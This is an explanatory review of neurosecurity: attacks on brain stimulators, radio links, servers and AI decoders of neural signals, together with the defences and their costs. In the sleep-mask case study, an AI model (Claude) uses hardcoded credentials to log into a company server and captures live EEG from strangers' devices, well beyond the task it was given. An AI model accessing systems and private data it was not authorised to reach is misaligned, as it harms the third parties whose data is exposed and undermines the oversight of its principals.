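# Security and manipulation risks when AI systems mediate neural interfaces

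## How a neural interface works and where AI sits in it

A neural interface is a device that records from the nervous system, stimulates it, or does both. Examples range from headbands that record brain waves during sleep to implants that treat Parkinson's disease with small electrical pulses. Those that turn brain signals into commands or speech are called brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), and some let paralysed people type or talk. Brain signals are noisy and vary from person to person, so these devices need software to interpret them, and AI models now do a growing part of that work.

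Neurosecurity is the protection of neural devices, their data and their users from interference. The term goes back to *Neurosecurity* by Denning, Matsuoka and Kohno (2009), who applied the principles and methods of computer security to neural engineering. They argued that good engineering practice, medical trials and ethical review can together produce a safe device, but that none of these ensures the device will withstand someone trying to "alter, block, or eavesdrop on neural signals".

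### One signal round the loop

In a BCI that moves a cursor, the signal begins when the user tries to move a hand. Active groups of neurons produce small voltages. Electrodes on the scalp, on the surface of the brain or inside it pick up these voltages, an amplifier strengthens them, and a converter turns them into numbers. A radio link or cable carries the numbers to a phone or computer, where software removes noise and computes features, such as the strength of a particular brain rhythm. The decoder is the model that estimates the user's intention or brain state from recorded brain signals. In this case it turns the features into a movement, and an application moves the cursor. The user sees where the cursor went and adjusts, which produces new brain activity for the electrodes to record.

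*Advancing Brain-Computer Interface Closed-Loop Systems for Neurorehabilitation* (Williams, Anik and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard account of this path, which runs from signal acquisition through feature extraction and feature translation to device output. *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) adds stimulation, which the standard account omits, by letting the path run in both directions. To stimulate the brain, an application specifies a treatment aim, software turns the aim into a stimulation pattern, the hardware translates the pattern into electrical values, and the electrodes deliver the pulses. A device that also records can then measure the brain's response and adjust the next pulse accordingly. This cycle of measuring the brain, acting on it and measuring again is called a closed loop.

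Manufacturers differ in where they put the computing. López Bernal and colleagues distinguish a local set-up, in which the headset or implant communicates only with a nearby phone or computer, from a global one, in which the phone or computer sends the data to internet servers for decoding. Even a fully implanted device needs something outside the body to configure it. Each extra machine on the path is another place where an attacker might reach the data.

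The loop also changes with use. Brain signals and electrodes change slowly and make the decoder less accurate, a process known as drift. Users change too. *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Nagarajan, 2026) cites recent work in which people gained control of a BCI through structured changes in their own neural activity. Williams and colleagues note that signals vary so much between people that developers have to recalibrate the system for each new user. A safety test therefore covers one decoder and one brain at one moment, and both may be different a year later.

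### Three families of device

Consumer wearables are the most accessible neural interfaces. They use electroencephalography (EEG), which records brain activity through electrodes on the scalp, and companies such as Emotiv and NeuroSky sell them for games, entertainment and wellness. According to *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025), wellness headsets give only rough estimates of states such as stress or focus, and muscle movement or outside noise easily disrupts their readings. Two headbands, FRENZ and Elemind, track the wearer's EEG as it changes and respond with sounds intended to influence the sleeping brain, so consumers can already buy a closed-loop device that requires no surgery or prescription.

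Implanted stimulators have a much longer medical record. In deep brain stimulation (DBS), a pulse generator under the skin sends electrical pulses through electrodes implanted deep in the brain. Over 100,000 people had received DBS, mostly for movement disorders, by the time *Brainjacking* (Pycroft, Boccard and colleagues, 2016) reviewed its security. Clinicians adjust the generator wirelessly so that patients do not need an operation each time their treatment needs tuning. The generator must therefore accept instructions from outside the body.

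Implanted BCIs for movement and speech have reached far fewer people. Tu (2026) sorts them by whether the electrodes sit in the brain tissue, on its surface, or inside a vein. Tu's review finds the safety evidence fragmented. Study groups are small and sometimes overlap, long-term surveillance is incomplete, and few devices have been removed from patients and examined, so Tu declines to call any of the designs generally safe. Even so, Alexander (2026), in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead*, describes the most advanced companies as moving from early feasibility studies to pivotal trials, the large studies on which regulators base an approval.

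One device can already belong to more than one family. Alexander reports that a stroke patient has used an implant from the German company CorTec both to receive therapeutic stimulation and to control a computer. The company believes this is the first such case. Anyone assessing such a device has to ask the questions that apply to stimulators as well as those that apply to BCIs.

### Where AI sits

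AI can enter the loop as the decoder, as the controller or as an assistant that completes what the decoder started.

AI has advanced furthest in the decoder. Williams and colleagues list methods from simple statistical classifiers to neural networks, nearly all of which learn from recorded examples. Developers now also train large general models on pooled recordings, hoping to adapt them to a new person with little extra data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that one of these, BrainWave, was trained on more than 40,000 hours of recordings from the scalp and from inside the skull. The strongest evidence from daily life comes from one man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) describes his two years of independent daily use. In September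 2026, Paradromics (2026) announced that the first participant in its trial had used a fully implanted device to speak in real time, choosing her own words. These results show what a decoder can do for a particular person, but not how often a decoder would fail across a hundred users.

A controller is the rule or model that decides when and how strongly a device stimulates. It need not involve AI, since a conventional deep brain stimulation (DBS) generator just delivers the pulses a clinician has set. NeuroPace's epilepsy implant stimulates when it detects the start of a seizure, and in 2020 López Bernal and colleagues counted it as the only clinically approved closed-loop brain stimulator. Adaptive DBS, which adjusts its pulses to measured brain activity, was then a research aim and has since entered treatment.

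The AI assistant is the newest component. It completes uncertain output from the decoder by proposing the rest of a sentence, smoothing the path of a robotic arm or carrying out a multi-step task. Language models already help some speech BCIs choose likely words. Agents that act on the user's behalf are mostly still demonstrations. In one from 2025, a paralysed man with a Synchron implant controlled his smart home without giving a separate command for every step.

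An AI assistant can raise a neural interface's task score, which makes the interface itself harder to evaluate. When the neural evidence is weak, a fluent sentence may come more from the language model than from the person, and a robotic arm may reach the cup because the software took over the movement. Nagarajan asks that studies report when the assistant acts alone, when it asks for confirmation and when it hands back control, so that readers don't mistake its contribution for better decoding.

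### What security has to protect

Computer security has three standard goals, which correspond closely to the threats that Denning and colleagues named. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can see the data, so eavesdropping violates it. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or commands without authority. Availability means that the system works when its user needs it, so an attacker can violate it by blocking a signal. López Bernal and colleagues add safety, which in their account covers psychiatric and psychological harm as well as physical injury.

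For a headset that only records, a failure of confidentiality may be the worst outcome. Integrity matters more in a BCI, because a false command can turn a wheelchair or produce speech the user didn't intend. In a stimulator, changing the settings changes the dose of treatment. Pycroft and colleagues call unauthorised control of a brain implant "brainjacking", and they infer its possible effects from side effects that doctors have seen in ordinary treatment. Stopping stimulation abruptly can cause a severe rebound of symptoms. Altered stimulation can make movement worse than it was before treatment, cause pain, or disturb mood and impulse control, because the electrodes lie close to tissue with other functions. Most generators have built-in limits that prevent dangerous settings in normal use, but an attacker might bypass them and damage brain tissue.

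Pycroft and colleagues thought such attacks unlikely to kill directly, and they called several of their own scenarios highly speculative because these would require detailed medical knowledge or long, continuous access to the victim's device. But Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, argue that a suitable stimulator could induce a seizure, with potentially fatal results. Both papers rely on physiology and clinical experience, so they show that injury is plausible but give little indication of how likely it is. Pycroft and colleagues also note that implants fail fairly often for innocent reasons and that doctors rarely run diagnostics on a failed one, so an attack could be mistaken for a fault and go uncounted.

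In a closed loop, a controller that works exactly as designed will compute the wrong pulse if someone corrupts the recording. López Bernal and colleagues also worry that automation makes patients and clinicians less alert, because they assume the device is working. Availability matters more in an implant, too. Schroder, Sirbu and colleagues point out in *Cyber Risks to Next-Gen Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2025) that most medical devices sit outside the body or are easy to reset, whereas a disabled brain implant can mean another operation.

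### Where an attacker could get in

López Bernal and colleagues classified the known attacks by the phase of the loop each affects. Bagley and colleagues extended this classification in July 2026 to cover factories, cloud servers and the machine-learning models themselves. How exposed a device is in practice depends on the access an attacker needs. Schroder and colleagues use four grades of access from a standard scoring system for software flaws: physical contact; local access, which includes control of a phone paired with the device; access from another machine on the same network; and access from anywhere over the internet. They judge remote attacks on BCIs a greater risk than physical ones.

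| Part of the loop | What an attacker could do | Access required | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Hide functions in a chip, replace firmware, swap the device | A hand in manufacture, shipping or storage | Cases from network equipment and access cards (Bagley and colleagues) |
| The user's senses | Show images or play sounds that provoke a revealing or false brain response | Control of what the user sees or hears; to extract secrets, also the recorded EEG | Experiments with consumer headsets (López Bernal and colleagues) |
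| Electrodes and amplifier | Add false signals by radio | A transmitter about three metres away, even behind a wall; no access to the software | Demonstrated on three EEG applications (Bagley and colleagues) |
| Implanted stimulator | Change or stop stimulation, drain the battery | Its programming link or the external programmer | Inferred from attacks on insulin pumps and heart defibrillators (Pycroft and colleagues) |
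| Radio link | Read, alter or replay data | Radio range | Demonstrated on a consumer headset (López Bernal and colleagues) |
| Phone or computer | Install malware or a fake app, steal passwords | Often remote, through the internet or an app store | Familiar from ordinary computing |
| Decoder | Force wrong outputs, plant hidden behaviour, extract private data | The incoming signal, the training data, or permission to query the model | False outputs and hidden behaviour demonstrated in EEG research (Bagley and colleagues) |
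| Cloud servers | Copy many users' recordings, send out a corrupted model | Stolen credentials or a flaw at the provider, from anywhere | Breaches of general cloud providers (Bagley and colleagues) |

There is more evidence for consumer EEG, which researchers can buy and test freely, than for implants, where the injuries would be worst. López Bernal and colleagues distinguish the problems they found in earlier work from the many they inferred themselves. They describe some of the entries, such as attacks that would recreate a neurological disease, as only theoretical for now. The map is best read as a list of places to test, and it does not rank problems by how often they occur.

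A remote attacker cannot touch the headset or come within radio range of the implant, but malware on the paired phone gives them local access, and the device may go on treating the phone as legitimate. Bagley and colleagues expect that device makers will have to deal with this risk, since phone companies have little reason to accept liability for an attack on someone's BCI.

No single defence covers the whole loop. Encryption protects data on the radio link but does not stop a false signal that enters at the electrode, because the device encrypts that signal too. This attack does not fit neatly into the four grades of access, since it needs neither contact nor a network. For the electrode, Bagley and colleagues recommend filtering and checks for the statistical traces that injected signals leave; heavy shielding would work better but is impractical on something a person wears. For the supply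 chain, they recommend that devices accept only firmware with a valid cryptographic signature. They also warn that attackers can combine attack surfaces, for instance by using a stolen credential to forge the signature that the supply-chain defence relies on.

*Mind the gap*, a 2025 paper on the oversight of research into implanted brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), notes that most institutional review boards, the committees that must approve studies on human subjects, have no cybersecurity expert. In most studies the main security risk is a data leak. With an implanted BCI, someone could also take control of the device, and a board without cybersecurity expertise may overlook that risk.

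### Harm with and without an attacker

Everything on the map involves an intruder. A neural interface can also work against its user without one, either because its maker wants something the user does not or because its model optimizes for a badly chosen goal.

A meditation headset that plays a pleasant sound whenever the EEG looks calm can go wrong in each of these ways. An outside attacker could feed it false signals. Researchers have demonstrated radio injection on three applications, including a neurofeedback meditation program. The maker could tune the headset to bring customers back every evening, whether or not they feel better. Or the model could reward an EEG pattern that has little to do with calm, even if everyone involved means well.

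*Yes, we can! But should we?* (2026) briefly observes that a company can have reason to favour a device its customers keep needing over one that helps them and lets them stop. Bhattacharjee and colleagues see a particular danger in neural interfaces because users cannot easily check how a model has read their brain signals, so a nudge towards a choice that benefits a third party might go unnoticed. This is too strong as a general claim, since a person spelling out a message can see a wrong letter on the screen, but it is more convincing for estimates of mood or attention and for stimulation the user does not feel. So far the concern rests on incentives and opportunity, without a documented case of a maker steering its users in this way.

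Security measures do not help if the maker's aims are the problem. The maker's signature on firmware, for example, proves only that the software came from the maker.

The badly chosen goal is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that a model is trained to improve in place of the user's actual welfare. *Yes, we can! But should we?* gives the example of a controller rewarded for reducing reported distress, which might relieve the distress or might make the person less inclined to report it. *Why Meditation Wearables Fail* (2026) argues that every current meditation wearable and neurofeedback system has a fault of this kind, because users learn to produce whatever the sensor rewards, which is not the benefit that the device promises. This is a strong claim, since it rests on the structure of such devices and not on a trial of each product. The fault can arise without any intention on the part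 of the machine. *When Certificates Fail* (2026) notes that EEG decoders are not strategic agents, yet they can still improve a proxy and pass a narrow safety test while failing the person who uses them.

Nagarajan defines "neuroadaptive overfitting" as a case where AI assistance that adapts over repeated use improves a short-term measure, such as speed or reduced effort, while an outcome chosen in advance for its lasting value to the user gets worse. In symbols, ΔP > 0 while ΔG < 0, where P is the short-term measure and G is the lasting one. The term covers only assistance that changes in response to the user. Nagarajan calls a fixed policy that helps too much "over-assistance", a simpler design error. The paper proposes ways to test the definition but reports no experiment. The definition requires someone to choose G before the study begins, because a device that records only speed and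 effort will show only improvement.

Sources of harm can be hard to tell apart by looking only at the device's behaviour. Brain signals drift naturally, so makers expect to recalibrate their decoders. Bagley and colleagues point out that an attacker who altered the signals gradually would cause the same decline in accuracy as natural drift, and that existing drift detectors cannot distinguish the two. A technician who recalibrates the decoder in response may be correcting for changes in the brain or training the decoder on the attacker's signals.

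## Securing the stimulator, its radio link and its server

An attacker can harm someone more directly through a stimulator than through a decoder, because a stimulator is designed to act on commands from outside the body. An attacker using a decoder must first corrupt a signal or a model.

### Why an implant accepts commands by radio

The right settings can differ between patients and change as a disease progresses. The clinician can adjust them without surgery by holding a programmer, a small dedicated computer, close to the generator and sending new settings through the skin. Many patients also have a simpler controller at home, which lets them restart the stimulation or make limited adjustments. If the implant does not check where a command came from, it will accept commands from a stranger's transmitter as well as the clinician's.

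For a long time, an attacker would have needed to get close to the patient and own unusual equipment. Pycroft and colleagues describe a short-range link that worked with the manufacturer's own programmer. By 2016, however, the newest generators used consumer radio standards such as Bluetooth. Manufacturers were replacing their expensive programmers with tablet and phone apps and considering adjustment over the internet. Apps are easier for patients to use, and remote adjustment saves them a trip to the clinic, but these changes also make attacks easier and may eventually allow them from another country.

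Going back to secret designs would not solve the problem. Pycroft and colleagues consider secrecy an unreliable protection, and it also keeps out the people most likely to report a flaw. Manufacturers don't like to share trade secrets with independent researchers, and a researcher who publishes a weakness risks a lawsuit under copyright law.

### Attacks with and without knowledge of the patient

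Pycroft and colleagues chose the word "brainjacking" by analogy with vehicle hijacking. They classify brainjacking attacks by what the attacker needs to know.

A blind attack, which requires no knowledge of the patient, could stop the treatment, drain the battery, damage brain tissue or steal information. Most generators store identifying details, including the patient's name, diagnosis and doctor. A brief interruption is usually just an annoyance, because the patient can switch the stimulation back on, although there is a risk that symptoms will rebound. If an attack permanently disabled the generator, the patient would need surgery to replace it.

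A targeted attack uses knowledge of the patient's illness and of where the electrodes lie. Besides the effects on movement, pain, mood and impulse control already mentioned, Pycroft and colleagues describe interference with the brain's reward system. This concerns them most, because an attacker might use it to reinforce harmful behaviour. It is also the hardest attack to carry out, since the attacker would need to watch the victim and keep control of the implant over time. When Pycroft and colleagues wrote, few patients had electrodes in the relevant region.

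A blind attack that works on one patient may work on everyone with the same model of implant, so designers have to make the implant itself resist it. Targeted attacks also depend on medical information, so protecting the implant includes securing the hospital's records. An attacker could combine the two by first stealing information from the implant and then using it to plan a more precise attack.

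### What researchers found in commercial implants

The most direct evidence comes from *Securing Wireless Neurostimulators* (Marin, Singelée and colleagues, 2018), which examined a widely used commercial neurostimulator from a leading manufacturer, working from the outside with inexpensive equipment. The implant and its programmer exchanged radio messages without encryption, which would have hidden their contents, or authentication, which would have let the implant reject messages that did not come from a genuine programmer. In the laboratory, the team could compromise patient data, replay commands that a real programmer had sent earlier, and send new commands of its own.

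These attacks assumed radio access to the implant. The researchers also studied a clinician's programmer, but they thought an attacker without one would just take longer, according to The Register's *Surprise! Wireless brain implants are insecure* (2018). They did not attack a patient, so the experiments show that the implant would accept a stranger's commands but don't measure how those commands would affect someone. In its headline, The Register warns that such implants "can be made to kill you". According to a blog summary of the paper, also titled *Securing wireless neurostimulators* (2018), Marin's team described some possible changes as life-threatening, whereas Pycroft and colleagues thought direct deaths were unlikely, but neither group had any cases of injury to study.

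The paper does not name the device, so patients cannot tell from it whether their own implant has the flaw. Manufacturers and government agencies have since published advisories that name products, but those for neurostimulators mostly concern the equipment around the implant. Medtronic (2018) published a bulletin about the N'Vision, a handheld programmer for some of its neurostimulators. A removable card in the programmer could hold unencrypted patient data, and someone who had the card and enough skill might alter it to run their own code on the programmer. In *Medtronic N'Vision Clinician Programmer (Update A)* (2018), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) rated the flaws' severity 6.3 out of 10 and judged that exploiting them took little skill.

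Medtronic began its bulletin by explaining that an outside researcher had acquired a programmer, which the company lends to doctors and never sells. Its main reassurance was still that an attacker would need physical access to one. Medtronic developed no product update, but advised hospitals to keep the cards under strict control and dispose of them properly.

A second case went better. In March 2023 CISA published *Medtronic Micro Clinician and InterStim Apps*, about a flaw that could reset the password of a clinician's app to its default. These apps control stimulators for the sacral nerves, at the base of the spine, not the brain. An attacker would again have needed physical access to the programming device, and even then could not have set the treatment outside its established limits. Medtronic reported the flaw itself and had an update ready, and CISA knew of no public exploit.

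Researchers have studied the security of heart implants more closely than that of neurostimulators. Both kinds of device have a small battery, stay in the body for years and must be accessible in an emergency. *Medtronic Conexus Radio Frequency Telemetry Protocol (Update C)*, a CISA advisory, gives a severity score of 9.3 to flaws in the radio link of several cardiac devices. The link sent sensitive data unencrypted and did not properly control access. Marin's team had found similar flaws in a neurostimulator. *Medtronic MyCareLink Patient Monitor*, a 2025 CISA advisory, covers a monitor used in patients' homes, which can be insecure even when the implant that relies on it is secure.

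Age alone does not explain these weaknesses. *Hacking a Biotronik cardiac pacemaker* (Laskov, 2026) summarises work by Moe, Alinejad and Karlsen, who found that one pacemaker did not authenticate changes to its settings or its firmware, the built-in software that runs it. They demonstrated some of the attacks from close range. *Hacket pacemaker* (Jørgenrud, 2026) reports that students at the Norwegian university NTNU, apparently in the same project, ran code of their choice on a pacemaker. Control of the firmware is more serious than control of the settings, because in many implants the firmware enforces the safe limits. These findings do not prove that a particular brain stimulator is vulnerable, but they make Marin's result harder to dismiss as one manufacturer's lapse.

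### Headsets and a sleep mask

Consumer devices are much easier to buy and take apart. Tarkhani and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Security & Privacy of Wearable Brain-Computer Interfaces*, attacked EEG products from Muse, NeuroSky and OpenBCI, which typically connect a head-mounted sensor to a phone or similar device. They looked for weaknesses in the hardware, software and network connections, and found more than 300 vulnerabilities. Some could leak a user's brain recordings, and the worst could let a remote attacker take control of a device that the user operates through the BCI.

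The total shows how little protection these products had, but not how many of the flaws could injure anyone. The same team built a defence that controls where sensitive data can travel within the software. It added less than 15% to the demands on memory and performance, which a phone or computer can handle. Four years later, team member Madhavapeddy still wrote in *Hitting a NERVE with attacks on AI-powered brain-computer interfaces* (2026) that the software on such devices had an "enormous and unguarded attack surface".

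An ordinary owner can easily discover these security problems by accident, as the owner of a sleep mask describes in *My smart sleep mask broadcasts users' brainwaves to an open MQTT broker* (February 2026). The mask, from a small Chinese company that had raised money on Kickstarter, recorded EEG and could vibrate, heat up, play sound and stimulate the muscles around the eyes with electrical pulses. Its app was unreliable and the mask kept disconnecting, so the owner asked Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, to work out how the mask communicated and to build a better control panel.

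Claude did so, and the owner could then operate every function of the mask, including the stimulation. While doing this, Claude found login details in the company's app that were the same in every copy. Claude used them to log in to the company's message server, which collects readings from devices and passes commands to them, and began to receive data from about 25 active devices belonging to other people. Some were air-quality monitors and room-occupancy sensors, and others were sleep masks sending live EEG. Claude captured a couple of minutes of EEG from two of the masks. One wearer appeared to be in REM sleep and the other in deep sleep.

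The owner also concluded that, because all the devices shared one login and one server, anyone who could read a stranger's brain waves could also send that stranger electrical pulses. The account demonstrates the eavesdropping but does not report that anyone tried the remote stimulation, which remains an inference. It is a strong inference, because the owner's own mask had accepted stimulation commands and the server was meant to carry commands as well as readings. Such an attack could have sent pulses to someone asleep, but they would have reached the muscles around the eyes and not the brain, so it would not have been brainjacking.

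Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly all of the technical analysis without help, in about 30 minutes. The owner told the company about the problem but did not name the company publicly, which protects other users for now but also keeps them from learning that they are at risk.

Each device needed its own credentials, and the server needed to restrict each account to its owner's device. Encrypting the connection would not have helped, because the login was valid. The mistake was familiar, since Pycroft and colleagues had already cited a US Department of Homeland Security warning about fixed passwords in medical devices.

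The case also weakens the older assumption that an attacker needs rare expertise. Tarkhani, Madhavapeddy and their colleagues report in *NERVE Attacks* (2026) that generative AI makes attacks on BCIs easier for non-experts. The paper deals largely with attacks on signals and decoders, including false signals that imitate real ones, but its point about skill applies to the server as well. Even with AI, an attacker still has to get near the patient if the implant uses a short-range link.

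### What simulated attacks on neurons can show

Researchers cannot ethically test the worst attacks on people, so some use simulations instead. *Cyberattacks on Miniature Brain Implants to Disrupt Spontaneous Neural Signaling* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and colleagues, 2020) models two ways of disturbing individual neurons. *Eight Reasons Why Cybersecurity on Novel Generations of Brain-Computer Interfaces* (López Bernal, Huertas Celdrán and Martínez Pérez, 2021) extends the list to eight, each inspired by a known attack on computer networks.

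The researchers modelled part of a mouse's visual cortex with 276 simulated neurons. *Eight Reasons to Prioritize Brain-Computer Interface Cybersecurity*, the published version of the 2021 study, explains that realistic maps of the connections between neurons are lacking. The researchers therefore took the connections from an artificial neural network they had trained to find the way out of a maze. They ran the model with and without each attack and counted how often the neurons fired. The most disruptive attack in the early part of the run reduced firing by almost 12%, and a different attack was the most disruptive towards the end, reducing firing by about 9%.

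These numbers can be used to compare patterns of disturbance within one model, but not to predict the effect on a person. The model does not simulate symptoms, and nobody knows whether a real brain would compensate for a 12% drop or fail because of it. The researchers justify counting spikes by pointing to ALS, in which neurons become overexcitable. They suggest that malicious stimulation could make the disease worse, but their simulated attacks reduced firing and so did not test this.

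The study also assumes that the attacker already controls an implant able to excite or silence chosen neurons, and doesn't examine the break-in itself. In 2020 the team acknowledged that its example devices were not yet commercial products. The simulations may help engineers decide what abnormal activity a future implant should detect, but they add almost nothing to an estimate of today's risk.

### How likely an attack is

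Pycroft and colleagues found no evidence that anyone had ever attempted brainjacking. Nine years later, Schroder and colleagues supported their warnings with laboratory demonstrations and healthcare data breaches, but they did not describe an attack on a patient's brain implant either. The absence of known victims in these papers is only partly reassuring, because clinicians do not routinely examine failed implants and the implants have too little memory to keep a detailed record of who has connected to them.

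Many people could have a motive to attack a stimulator. Pycroft and colleagues mention blackmail, personal malice and politics, and note that in 2008 attackers put flashing images on a website for people with epilepsy, apparently for amusement. Former US Vice President Dick Cheney reportedly had the wireless function of his heart implant disabled while in office. Pycroft and colleagues think the main obstacle for an attacker is getting access to the device. They consider any individual patient extremely unlikely to be a target, and advise doctors to discuss the subject without causing alarm.

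Later reports repeat this judgement without adding evidence. Help Net Security's *Researchers propose scheme to secure brain implants*, for example, describes the current risk as low in nearly the same words as Pycroft and colleagues, so it should not count as a second estimate.

Schroder and colleagues are more worried, partly because they consider a different device. They imagine an average patient with a modern, wireless BCI that can receive software updates and exchange data with other machines. They assume most attackers would be opportunists with limited skill, though a prominent patient might attract more skilled ones. Opportunists look for a flaw they can exploit in many people at once, and an internet connection lets one attacker try it on all of them. They also describe a mass attack that disrupts a whole society, which they call "one of the most severe cybersecurity threats imaginable".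 Such an attack on implanted BCIs would require a mass market that does not exist yet.

They also rank network attacks above physical ones, and examine physical attacks less closely, because they assume that implants are hard to reach inside the body. This is true of the implant but much less true of the programmer, as the Medtronic case shows. Their model is hypothetical and does not estimate how often either kind of attack would happen. It also treats attacks on the AI itself somewhat separately. Elsewhere in the paper, they call inputs designed to fool an AI model the primary risk to BCIs for the time being.

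Which threats to address first depends on what a device connects to. If a generator accepts only short-range commands, a person nearby and the programmer in the clinic matter most. If a device takes instructions through a phone or a cloud server, Schroder and colleagues are right to start with the network. The published cases fit this pattern. The two neurostimulator advisories involved equipment that an attacker would have had to hold, whereas Claude read data from the sleep masks of strangers whose location the owner did not know.

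### Defences and their costs

**Authentication and emergency access.** Doctors may need to change or stop stimulation in an unconscious patient their hospital has never treated. If only the patient's usual clinic has the password, the password requirement could delay treatment. Pycroft and colleagues conclude that an implant must have an emergency mode, but this gives attackers another way in.

To solve this, Marin and colleagues proposed that the implant generate a secret key from the random part of the patient's brain signal and pass it to the programmer as a very weak electrical signal through the skin. The programmer would have to touch the patient for a second or two. Both devices could then use the key to protect their messages without having shared a secret beforehand. According to the blog summary, someone even a few centimetres away could not pick up the key.

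The scheme assumes that a patient would notice a stranger touching them with a device, which is reasonable in many situations but less so on a crowded train or during sleep. The researchers also did not consider an attacker who had taken over the patient's smartwatch. They built a working prototype, using brain recordings from a mouse as an example signal. Since the scheme requires small changes to the hardware, it would mainly help people who receive future implants.

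Schroder and colleagues add that viewing data and changing settings should require separate permissions. A relative could then check the battery without being able to alter the treatment. The patient should also be able to block or reset a login. This needs careful design for people with paralysis, who might have to use the BCI itself to lock someone out of it.

Security measures that demand too much effort from patients can backfire. Pycroft and colleagues discuss a wearable "shield" that would mediate all communication with the implant. They expect it would improve security substantially, but only if patients remembered to carry it, and they worry that very burdensome measures could lead some people to abandon treatment.

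**Updates that the device can verify.** In 2016 no DBS generator could receive new firmware by radio, so doctors could not fix a firmware flaw without replacing the device. BCIs may have to work for 12 to 15 years, far longer than anyone can expect software to stay secure. Schroder and colleagues want every device to accept updates without surgery, check each update when it is downloaded, transferred and installed, and return to a working version if something goes wrong.

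The update channel then becomes the most valuable target in the system, because counterfeit firmware could remove the limits on ordinary commands. A digital signature from the manufacturer makes counterfeiting much harder. Pycroft and colleagues suggest also allowing updates only in a clinic. This would delay the fix for a serious flaw, because thousands of patients might need appointments before they are safe.

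Signatures do little against tampering before the device reaches the patient. Bagley and colleagues recommend giving each unit its own digital credential in the factory, so that a counterfeit cannot pass as genuine. A stronger method derives the credential from tiny physical differences between chips, so the factory never has to record a secret that someone could steal. Both methods could miss a malicious circuit already in the chip's design. Laboratories can look for one with optical imaging or an electron microscope, but only in a sample of devices.

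**Ransomware.** Bagley and colleagues warn that criminals could block a DBS generator and demand money to restore it. They cite a rise of nearly 50% in ransomware attacks of all kinds in 2025 as a reason for concern, not as evidence of attacks on implants. Attackers might also lock the computers that a clinic uses to program implants. The implants would still work, but nobody could adjust them.

The usual defence is to allow only software that a security team has approved. This makes a system less flexible, which matters little for an implant but more for a hospital computer. Whether to allow remote repair is harder to decide. A manufacturer that can erase and reinstall an implant's software from a distance can rescue patients quickly, but an attacker who gains the same access can disable their implants just as quickly. Paying the ransom is no substitute for remote repair, because criminals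 may supply a key that does not work.

**Encryption and battery life.** Many generators have non-rechargeable batteries that last from less than a year to a decade. Replacing a battery requires surgery, so manufacturers avoid anything that uses extra power. Schroder and colleagues cite a 2020 survey in which none of seven BCIs encrypted its data. They call the seven leading products on the market, but the list includes research designs as well as commercial devices.

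The same survey weakens the battery argument because it includes HALO, a new research design that could encrypt data while staying below the survey's safety limit of 15 milliwatts. Manufacturers therefore can't dismiss encryption as impossible in a new implant, even if adding it to an old one would shorten the battery's life. As a compromise, Schroder and colleagues propose encrypting everything that leaves the body but making encryption optional for data stored inside an implant with no physical port. Rechargeable batteries also make the extra drain from encryption less of a problem.

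The simplest defence is to switch the radio off. Schroder and colleagues argue that BCIs need a connection only when they transfer data or change settings, and they want patients to control when this happens and to remove devices they no longer trust. This works much better for a stimulator that runs by itself for weeks than for a speech BCI, whose user may depend on a nearby computer for every word. A speech BCI can still keep its local link and stay off the internet for most of the day. The switch should not be solely in a phone app, because malware on the phone could turn the connection back on.

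**Limits fixed in hardware.** Manufacturers usually set the maximum safe stimulation in software. In the 2023 Medtronic case, such limits would have restricted what an intruder could do, but they are only as trustworthy as the firmware. A circuit that cannot deliver more than a certain charge would still limit stimulation whatever happened to the software.

Because nobody can change the upper limit on stimulation later, the manufacturer must set it high enough for every patient who might need strong stimulation. The limit can therefore prevent burns or tissue damage, but not all the harm possible within the permitted range. Stopping stimulation altogether can cause harm without exceeding the limit, and so can a modest change that makes one particular patient depressed. Preventing such harm requires authentication, narrower limits for each patient and, where the controller learns, restrictions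 on what it may try.

An attacker can block a radio link without breaking any encryption, and links also fail by accident, so the designer has to decide in advance what the device will do when it loses its link. A robotic arm or a wheelchair should usually stop. Stopping a stimulator could bring on rebound symptoms, which an attacker might want, so it would generally be safer for the stimulator to continue with the last settings that a clinician approved.

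Continuing can also be wrong. If the attacker changed the settings before cutting the link, the implant would keep delivering the wrong treatment. The implant therefore needs a protected copy of the approved settings, and the patient needs a simple way to restore them without the phone, the server or the radio link.

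## Testing the decoder against false and corrupted signals

Authentication can confirm that a command came from the right device, but not that the decoder identified the user's intent correctly. A wheelchair will carry out a properly signed "forward" command even if the user was trying to stop. Anyone assessing a BCI therefore has to test the decoder as well. Recordings of volunteers in a quiet room are not enough, because a decoder that does well on ordinary signals can fail badly on slightly altered ones.

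### Why a small change can fool an accurate decoder

An adversarial input is a signal altered on purpose to make a model give a wrong output. The alteration can be too small to see on a plot of the recording. It can still change the output because a decoder adds up evidence from many voltage readings, and one second of EEG can contain thousands of them.

A very simple decoder might multiply each of 10,000 readings by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01 and add up the results. It chooses "left" if the total is positive and "right" if it is negative. If a recording has a total of 1, the decoder chooses "left". If someone then changes every reading by 0.02, always in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2, to −1, and the decoder chooses "right". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02, which is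 far too little to change the decoder's choice.

An ordinary accuracy test uses natural recordings, in which noise almost never aligns in this way to cause a decoding error. The test can therefore measure accuracy correctly and still miss the weakness. Real decoders are more complicated than this one, but many of them share the problem.

Attackers can interfere with a decoder at different points. Someone who can add recordings to the training data may plant a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Someone who has broken into the software can alter the data during use, just before it reaches the decoder. Someone with a radio transmitter can change the voltage that the electrodes pick up without breaking into the software. Makers need a separate defence for each attack. They can check the training data for backdoors and shield against radio signals, for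 example, but neither measure replaces the other.

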